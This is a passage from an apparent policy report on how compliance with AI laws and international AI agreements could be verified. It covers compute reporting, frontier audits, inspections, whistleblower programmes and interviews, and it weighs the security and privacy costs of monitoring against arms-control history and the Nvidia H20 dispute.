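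Requiring developers to report their total computing power would close a different gap. The American thresholds apply to one model at a time, so a developer could train ten separate models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each, or 9 × 10²⁶ in all, without having to report any of them. If it also had to declare how many chips it controlled and how it had divided their time between training, inference and research, an authority could use compute accounting to look for undeclared work. The authority would still need its own count of the chips, in case the developer left some out. The revoked federal order came closest to this kind of reporting by requiring reports on clusters.

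Most reports today are documents written for people. With machine-readable records, each training run would have an entry with fixed fields for the start and end dates, the site, the number and type of chips, the operations performed, the energy used and the hash of the finished weights. A program could then check the entries for inconsistencies. If a developer reported 5 × 10²⁵ operations from 10,000 H100s in 90 days, the chips would have had to run at about 64 percent of their peak speed. That rate is possible but higher than usual, so an inspector might ask about it. The program could also flag chips that appear in two runs during the same week, or energy figures that don't match the utility's.

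Detailed records would reveal a lot about a company's business. To limit this, the company could first hand over only a hash of each entry, then disclose the entries the authority picks, as in the sampling schemes for data-centre traffic.

Incident rules also need a lower reporting threshold. The European code already asks signatories reporting an incident to include any near misses (events that could have become serious incidents but did not) that seem connected to it. A duty to report near misses even without a related incident would provide evidence before anyone was hurt. It would also lead to many more reports, and developers might hesitate to write down events that could later count against them. The code addresses this worry by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

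Some of these changes would not need a new law in New York, where the state's office may consider additional reporting requirements if they would serve safety and transparency. The RAISE Act gives information gathered after an incident as an example. In California, the legislature would have to act because the Department of Technology can only make recommendations.

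## Checking reports through auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers

Instruments can check only part of a report. A power meter reading may contradict a reported figure for energy use, but it can't show that managers overruled their own safety staff, or that a developer ran a test five times and reported only the best result. A Verifier needs people to find this out by reading internal records, visiting sites and talking to employees.

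### Auditors and levels of assurance

An auditor is an outside expert who examines a company's confidential records and systems and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. The costs are their rough estimates, and the dates are their forecasts from January 2026.

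| Level | Time and access | What the audit can find | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one model, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; by mid-2026 |
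| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and the authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; altered chips | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, attestation by chips, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

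Suppose a developer secretly trains a second model. An AAL-1 auditor tests only the model the company provides. An AAL-2 auditor sees some records of computing use but assumes that the rest look similar and that nobody is lying. At AAL-3, the auditor accounts for all the company's chips and would probably notice the unreported use, unless the company had also tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 also allows for tampering, and Brundage and colleagues call its results "treaty-grade".

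Most audits so far have been much more limited. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or even basic documentation on training, and they seldom had more than a few weeks to work. Only a few hundred people did such assessments full-time. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release, so an agreement between the United States and China would have little to build on in China.

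### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois is the first American state to require audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the similar laws in California and New York do not require audits. The Illinois law uses the same thresholds as those two laws, and skipping the audit carries the same maximum fines as a violation in New York.

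The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can protect its secrets by making auditors read the material on its premises and forbidding them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it. State officials also get a redacted copy.

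The audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and model reports. Since each developer writes its own framework, a company with a vague one may pass easily. The law does not expressly require auditors to test a model or count chips, so how thorough the audits are will depend largely on how "reasonably necessary" is interpreted.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. But an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

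The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. Half continued to hire and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
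- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- a second team repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

When plants hired their own auditors, 29 percent of the readings falsely showed compliance with the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent and the plants polluted less.

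Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so it is unlikely that the researchers had simply found more honest people. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together.

Gujarat already required auditors to get a new certificate every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Illinois has neither safeguard. These rules had not prevented the false readings in Gujarat. However, pollution is easier to remeasure than the quality of a company's safety decisions. A second team could repeat an AI auditor's model tests, but it might reasonably disagree with the auditor's judgement of how managers handled a warning.

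Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from audits that the audited company pays for. They list insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry-wide levy as possible funding sources, but find too little evidence to recommend one. Their AAL-3 already requires someone other than the company to pay.

### Routine visits and inspections on demand

Inspectors work for the Verifier, and a law or treaty gives them the right to enter. Routine inspections cover declared sites, on a schedule or at random, and sometimes inspectors are stationed at a site permanently. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet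 inspectors did the same in Utah.

Resident inspectors at a data centre could count chips, check seals and watch technicians replace parts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also proposes visits to chip factories and to AI developers, where inspectors would read documents and interview staff. Routine visits do not help with undeclared sites, because inspectors do not know where those sites are.

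For those sites, a treaty can allow challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand one at short notice at any facility in any member state, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever demanded one.

Such a demand amounts to a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and its choice of site may reveal what its spies know. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states tend not to demand inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. The right may still have deterred some violations without being used, but no one can tell how many. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), nevertheless treats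 challenge inspections as a critical function.

### How strong inspection rules have been

Two teams analysed Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements during a two-day research event in April 2026, so their results are preliminary. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score depends mostly on how many verification methods the rules include, how much inspectors may see, whether inspections happen automatically, and how many stages of a weapon's life the rules cover.

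| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | United States and Soviet Union | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | United States and Russia | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | Iran and six world powers | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | Many states | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | 18.82 |
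| Antarctic Treaty | Many states | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Many states | 13.82 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than the rest. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explains the exceptions better than how dangerous the weapons were. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to inspect the other and had similar means of doing so. This balance is rare when many states negotiate together, though the Iran deal was strong without two equal rivals.

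The scores measure written rules, using weights the researchers chose, and do not show how many violations inspectors caught. Although New START had strong rules, the two sides failed to renew it. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have some of the symmetry of the START treaties, but Wan and colleagues expect any oversight of leading models to remain selective and less intrusive.

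Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In two-party treaties, the states inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. In treaties with many members, an international body supplied the inspectors about 47 percent of the time. These bodies used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

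### Inspections triggered by anomalies

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation that would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with telemetry that companies volunteer. Sufficiently unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to request one or make an accusation.

The members would have to agree in advance how unusual a reading must be to trigger an inspection. Suppose the organisation monitors 100 data centres and checks each one's readings weekly. If each honest site triggers a false alarm one week in a thousand, inspectors will make about five needless visits a year. At one week in thirty, they will make more than 170, and governments will soon tire of them.

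A trigger works only where there are data, so a site that generates its own power and runs on smuggled chips might never set one off. A government could also turn the inspectors away, although its refusal would be a violation that everyone could see.

Hiring inspectors may be harder than designing the trigger. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes every few months, so inspectors would have to revise their procedures constantly, whereas the procedures for chemical weapons inspections have changed little since 1997.

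### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower is someone, usually an insider, who reports a violation. Large AI projects have many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. An undeclared data centre also needs builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants, any of whom might notice something wrong. That is why Koopmanschap and Barten, who could not rule out large hidden sites, suggest whistleblower programmes to complement satellites and power records.

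*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 87 percent seemed to have moral motives, often alongside others. Money played a part in 27 percent of cases, even though rewards were rarely available. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and four people received death threats.

At least two-thirds of these whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. A report within a year is quick for a fraud that lasts years, but often too late to stop a three-month training run.

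The sample contains only people who spoke up and succeeded, most of them in the United States. It cannot show how many others knew and kept quiet.

Rewards can offset some of what whistleblowers lose by speaking up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Beri and Baker recommend similar rates for AI, along with anonymous reporting, legal protection and enough staff to process the tips. To discourage false allegations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report. Under a treaty, though, there may be no fine to share, so the Verifier would need its own reward fund.

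The Illinois law forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the whistleblower every month. These protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who only maintains the chips, have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and the act offers no rewards to whistleblowers.

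### When the state is the violator

Laws against retaliation give whistleblowers little protection if the government itself ordered the violation. The government may watch its employees on camera or control their computers, so an encrypted message is not safe enough. Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the Verifier guards. Every visit would last equally long, so that nobody could tell from its length who had reported something.

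During the visit, employees could privately read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work. Even an engineer unaware of a secret project could notice that the declaration misstates how many chips their team used in March. Employees could describe a possible violation and say where to look, but to protect trade secrets, they would not be allowed to hand over code or model weights.

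Scher and Thiergart suggest asylum for whistleblowers and think a programme could be ready in less than a year. Scher would also offer asylum to their families, since a government can punish relatives who stay behind. None of this helps if the people who know about the violation are never sent to the building. The Verifier can compare the Prover's staff list with scientific publications and social media, but secret projects tend to employ people who rarely appear in either.

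### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it during the project. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one report is about 87 percent.

The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| People who know | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each | 0.025% chance each |
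|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 22% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.5% |

Nobody has measured how likely each person in a secret AI project is to cause a leak. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar model to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay secret. From three exposed scandals, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, Grimes calculated that each person's chance of causing a leak was at least 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 a year. The last column of the table uses the highest of these figures. They are deliberately low, because Grimes counted far more people as informed than probably were. But the calculation includes only secrets that came out, which biases the figures upward. Rewards and safe channels for whistleblowers should raise the chance of a leak, but Grimes's highest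 figure would have to rise fortyfold to reach 1 percent a year.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do in a secret project. They have passed the same loyalty checks, hear the same justifications and fear the same police. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the government has frightened all its staff into silence, and otherwise each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting. The average is still 1 percent per person, but the chance of at least one report falls from 87 to 49 percent. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long such silence can last, even among tens of thousands of people.

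A government can also keep the group small. With 20 informed people instead of 200, the chance of a report falls to 18 percent, even if each person decides independently. A team of 20 could hardly build and run a huge data centre today, but AI systems are taking over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that some people, such as managers and maintenance staff, will still be needed. They also raise the possibility of requiring that AI systems doing engineering work be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though a violator could try to remove that training.

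### Interviews

Interviews may reveal a violation even when nobody chooses to blow the whistle. Inspectors can ask several engineers separately what a group of chips was doing in a certain week. If the declaration is true, their answers should roughly agree. To hide a false declaration, the engineers would all have to learn the same story beforehand, including details that nobody expected to come up.

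Baker and colleagues find interviews attractive mainly because they are simple, need no new technology and have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Interviews can also protect other checks. Someone who wanted to defeat the security features of AI chips would probably need specialists in hardware security. One academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 of these specialists, so a Verifier could try to speak to most of them.

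Nobody knows how often interviews would catch a lie. A few well-prepared people may be able to give consistent false accounts, and Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. To prevent inspectors from using the interviews to collect trade secrets, the parties would also have to agree on a narrow set of questions, which would make answers easier to rehearse.

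Proposals differ on who should be present at interviews. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. But a researcher is unlikely to expose a government project in front of a government official. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing participants' safety, which seems more likely to produce honest answers.

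### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the Prover's consent. They recruit informants, intercept communications, break into computers and trace payments for chips or staff. Baker and colleagues prefer to leave this to states, which have decades of experience, because an international agency with its own spies would worry every member. Smaller countries could rely to some extent on the great powers' intelligence. If the United States and China were both parties to an agreement, each would have good reason to watch the other.

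Some treaties protect observation by national technical means. In the Uppsala data, ten clauses forbid interference with these means and seven forbid concealment, all in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest adding such protection to a treaty with many members, which would be new.

Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it needs few chips. Also, an agency often cannot show its evidence without exposing the source, so other governments have to take its word or wait for an inspection.

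Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three largely independent layers of verification. The layers are less independent when a project employs only a few loyal people, because those people are unlikely to report it, reveal it in an interview or become informants. Intelligence from intercepted messages and satellite images depends less on their loyalty.

Intelligence can also make the other checks easier. A satellite search might flag 500 suspicious buildings, which is far too many for inspectors to visit. An informant who names the right town may reduce the list to two or three, though inspectors still need the right to visit them.

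## What monitoring costs in security

A government that has kept its promises may still turn inspectors away, because they can learn more than whether it has complied. For example, inspectors who count the chips in a data centre also see where the guards stand. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

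### When no level of openness works

Their argument has four steps:

1. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals would both gain from limiting them if neither fell behind.
2. The Prover will respect a limit only if the Verifier would probably notice cheating. This requires a minimum of openness.
3. Openness also exposes weaknesses. If it exposes too many, the Verifier may prefer to exploit them by attacking or by arming itself, so the Prover can accept only a certain maximum.
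4. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of openness satisfies both sides, and they make no deal.

The problem disappears if the Verifier can see enough without the Prover's help, for instance by satellite, because the Prover then reveals nothing more by signing.

Coe and Vaynman also express the argument as a game. In each round, the Prover can secretly try to build a weapon at a cost *k*, and succeeds with probability λ. A finished weapon is worth *G*. If the Verifier finds out, the Prover loses *S*, the benefits of the agreement. The Verifier finds out either when the weapon is finished or when monitoring detects a failed attempt, which it does with probability τ. Without the discount that the model applies to later benefits, cheating does not pay as long as

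(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100, *k* is 1 and λ is 10 percent. Cheating is then not worthwhile if monitoring detects at least 39 percent of failed attempts. If the weapon were worth 150, this threshold would rise to 67 percent. Now suppose inspections good enough to detect more than 50 percent would also show the Verifier how to win a war. The two sides could agree on any detection rate between 39 and 50 percent in the first case, but could not agree in the second.

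In the model, a deal never requires certain detection. If monitoring revealed only whether the Prover was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. The side effects of monitoring therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

The model assumes that monitoring never makes an innocent Prover look guilty, but Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. This matters for AI because several of the checks described earlier could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

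### Battleships, palaces and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow the work, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on air forces would have required inspections, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused to be inspected, largely because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

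Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Almost all the incidents involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

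Coe and Vaynman cite a study that found considerable evidence against the usual explanation, that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, and none for it. Whichever explanation is right, the case shows that a Verifier can easily misread a refusal.

The INF Treaty talks show that negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting missile facilities anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round, it asked for intrusive inspections at only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing how the other missiles worked. Both sides signed in 1987, knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

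According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would have found unsafe to allow at home, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off can't account for all of that spending, since other disputes also stood in the way of agreement. But very different governments recorded the same fear in their internal documents, so it is hard to dismiss as an excuse.

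### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests. Seismic stations could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious events. Kennedy (1963) recalled in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the United States had first asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year and then for eight to ten, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. The Harvard Crimson reported that by March the two sides were stuck, with the United States at seven and the Soviet Union at three.

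The difference between three and seven inspections was small in practice. Suppose that 50 events a year remained unexplained and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. With either number, the inspectors would have had to choose well which events to inspect. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that no scientist had calculated either number of inspections. Each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept.

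The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared that inspectors would spy. In July 1962 the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared even more about hiding his relative weakness, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their talks. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site. But Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that he would have to oppose a treaty with only two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador*.

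On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three on-site inspections a year. *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, by the chief American negotiator, Harriman, reports that Khrushchev compared the American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat. Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away. He still accepted "black boxes", automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil.

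That summer, the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. It did not ban underground tests.

### When new technology helps

Khrushchev's preference for boxes over people fits the analysis in Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). A host can decide where an inspector goes but cannot control where the inspector looks or prove afterwards what they remember. It can, however, fix a camera's direction and resolution. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control, meaning that the parties can limit what a tool collects and show each other that the limit works.

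Two other effects also matter. A technology makes agreements easier if it lets the Verifier see more from outside the Prover's territory. It makes them harder if it helps the Prover hide violations, though it may also help the Prover protect legitimate secrets. Vaynman applied these ideas to four technologies:

| Technology | Effect on agreements | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | More likely | They watch from outside, so signing exposes nothing new |
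| Drones | More likely if the Verifier uses them without permission, less likely if the Prover has to admit them | The Prover cannot be sure what a drone over its territory is recording |
| 3D printing | Mixed | It makes banned production easier to hide but creates digital records |
| AI that analyses data | Less likely | The Prover cannot tell what a rival's AI might work out from harmless-looking data |

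These are forecasts rather than trial results. Vaynman also expected AI to fail in odd ways that would make it unreliable for monitoring. AI has improved greatly since 2021, which weakens that objection but strengthens the worry about what a rival's AI could infer.

Monitoring can also expose the Verifier's secrets. If its best sensor is secret, the Verifier would have to reveal how the sensor works to assure the Prover that it collects only what it should. Vaynman therefore sees an advantage in well-known and even outdated equipment, which both sides already understand.

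### What AI monitoring could expose

Each method of checking AI could tell the Verifier more than it needs to know:

| Method | What the Verifier wants to know | What else it might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Where the chips are | Which buildings to attack in a war |
| Power readings | Whether the chips are training a model | The model's design, and when the developer starts and finishes its runs |
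| Traffic records and replays | Whether the declared work took place | The weights, and who the customers are |
| Code review and training records | Whether the methods comply | Methods that a rival could copy |
| Visits and interviews | Whether the declaration is complete | Military work at the site, and employees whom a spy could recruit |

Theft of weights is the most serious of these risks. A stolen model is ready to use, whereas an inspector who learned how a missile worked would still have needed a factory to build one. Even a very large model fits on a wallet-sized drive. Every extra machine that processes the weights, and every extra person with access to it, gives a thief another opportunity. A neutral verification facility that tested several companies' models would be an especially attractive target.

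Physical measurements can reveal a model's design without access to its files. The parts of a model differ in how much they calculate and how much data they move, so a chip's power use rises and falls in a pattern that reflects the model's structure. Someone who knows the chip and records this pattern with a fast enough sensor may be able to estimate how many layers the model has and how large they are, though this is much less information than the weights contain.

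The Verifier can reduce this leak by measuring no faster than necessary. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took millions of readings a second, but Kimpson and colleagues needed only two a second to recognise training in their simulation. A meter that slow, placed on the supply of a whole site, combines the activity of thousands of chips into one reading. It would still show when large runs start and stop, which a competitor would like to know.

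Declaring a data center's location gives little away if outsiders have already found it. Epoch AI has mapped many of the largest sites from public sources, and a rival's satellites have presumably found more. A complete list would reveal more, because it would include sites that outsiders had missed and show which buildings hold the most chips.

The same data centre may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley warns that a monitor trying only to confirm the size of a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites support national security. Each report might reveal little, but a rival could combine years of them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications. It could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

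### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Governments can quickly come to suspect monitoring features in chips, as a 2025 dispute showed. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, meaning hidden ways to track the chips or switch them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. The US government had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales in China only about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

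In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator said US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. It added that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature.

Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control. In August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that chips should never have such features because hackers would find and exploit them. He cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

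Reber was also responding to proposed US legislation. The original Chip Security Act left room for remote kill switches as well as tracking, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

Reber accepted optional software that customers control and objected only to controls built into the hardware. Nvidia's position has since shifted, as overseas cloud companies cannot refuse the tracking software it announced in November 2026. Congressman Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia, reported by Newsroom America, also supports the Chinese regulator's claim that tracking is feasible, but the account is not evidence that the H20 contained a hidden tracker.

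China's suspicion would be reasonable even if Nvidia was telling the truth, because a dishonest company would issue the same denial. Fully examining a chip destroys it, so a clean result would not prove that other chips are clean, and a later software update could change how those chips behave. Nvidia also has to obey its own government, which could order it to add a feature and keep it secret.

The same suspicion would undermine an AI agreement on both sides. American chips in a Chinese data centre might let the US government spy on the site or shut it down in a crisis. American inspectors would have just as little reason to trust attestations from Chinese chips.

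### Ways to reveal less

One remedy is separate monitoring devices, which both sides can examine. The two states could build more of them than they need and let each side choose some at random to take apart. Suppose one side makes 100 and the other takes apart 50. If ten contain a hidden transmitter, the chance of choosing at least one of them is 99.9 percent. If only one does, the chance is 50 percent, and one transmitter in the right place might be enough to steal a model. The method also fails if the hidden part is too small for the other side to recognise.

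A third party could do the monitoring instead and report only whether each state complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but only if both states trusted the third party to be impartial and to keep spies out. They might not, because the inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated.

Delaying disclosure protects secrets that lose their value quickly. A Prover could hand over hashes now and the records two years later, when rivals no longer have much use for the training methods. But the Verifier would learn of a forbidden model long after someone had trained and copied it. Delay suits rules on past military use better, because late evidence can still deter violations.

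Opening sites in stages has a related weakness. In 1962 the United States suggested dividing Soviet territory into zones and inspecting them in proportion to the disarmament completed. Khrushchev objected that nobody could confirm a 30 percent cut in missiles without knowing the total. Compute accounting has the same problem because it must start from the total number of chips.

States can also keep civilian AI sites separate from military ones. Inspections endanger security less when a site holds few other secrets. According to Coe and Vaynman, this is why the 2015 Iran deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. For AI, however, the exempt military sites could hide forbidden training. An agreement might limit how many chips these sites hold, and the Verifier could track deliveries without looking inside. At the speed assumed in earlier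 examples, 5,000 H100 chips would take about 16 years to perform 10²⁷ operations but only two months to perform 10²⁵, so the exemption would be tolerable only if the agreement set a high limit on training operations.

Information barriers, which engineers developed for inspecting nuclear warheads, are the most direct way to keep monitoring from revealing secrets. A detector measures the radiation from an object that may be a warhead. The full measurement would reveal secrets of the design, so it stays inside a sealed box, where a computer compares it with an agreed standard. The inspector sees only a light that shows whether the two match. The inspector has to trust that the box does not always show a match, and the host has to trust that it does not store or transmit the measurement.

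An AI version might show whether a training run stayed below a limit, or whether the model in use is the one that was tested. But if the Verifier could choose a new limit for each question, 20 yes-or-no answers would be enough to distinguish about a million possible sizes for the run. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the Verifier could ask them.

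Daley wants to make such protection a basic requirement, which he calls filterability. The Prover should be able to check what the Verifier collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

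Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, draws three warnings from the history of arms control:

- The evidence that shows compliance often reveals secrets too.
- Better monitoring can also mean better spying.
- Politicians decide how much verification is enough, and opponents of an agreement can always demand more.

His new claim is that in AI these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. A better tool for analysing data may add to the problem, because the Verifier can detect more with it but the Prover can no longer judge which data are safe to share.

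Daley tests the idea on a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He assumes each wants early warning of what the other is doing. A state that expected a lasting lead from winning the race would have little reason to join, however good the monitoring was.

The INF negotiations are the best evidence that better-designed inspections can reduce the fear of spying without leading to new demands. The final inspections covered fewer places than the first proposal and exposed fewer secrets, yet both sides found them good enough. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the Verifier also only has to make cheating unattractive, so a tool that increases detection without exposing more always helps.

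Even the test-ban talks fit Daley's loop only in part. The United States lowered its demand from as many as 20 inspections to seven while detection methods were improving, and Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that more automatic stations would shrink the area inspectors had to search. Better technology therefore reduced the access Washington wanted. The Soviet side still withdrew its offer, which supports Daley's point that engineering alone cannot settle the matter.

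Daley expects his remedies only to slow the loop, though he does not claim that it is unbreakable. He wants scientists from both countries to test monitoring tools together before their governments commit to positions, and to measure what the tools detect and what they leak. Seismologists did similar work for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

The reply to Daley is weakest when checking compliance requires examining the information the developer wants to keep secret. A sealed device could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing how the developer trained the model. But if a rule bans certain training methods, a person or an AI system has to examine the methods, and the Prover has to trust whoever controls that examination.

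## What monitoring costs in privacy

Governments and companies can negotiate over what inspectors may learn about them. Monitoring also exposes users of AI services, customers who rent chips, and the staff and researchers whose work the rules cover, but these people usually have no part in the negotiations.

### Stored conversations

Replay checks require someone to keep records. In the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues, the Prover keeps the full text of every question and answer for as long as the agreement requires. Their storage estimate assumes records are kept for a year.

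Baker and colleagues warn that such records could include medical data or classified intelligence, and that storing them may conflict with data protection rules. Storing them would also conflict with the "zero data retention" that some AI companies offer, which means not keeping customers' text. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping text for a month costs about 0.01 percent as much as running it through a large model, so cost would not discourage long storage.

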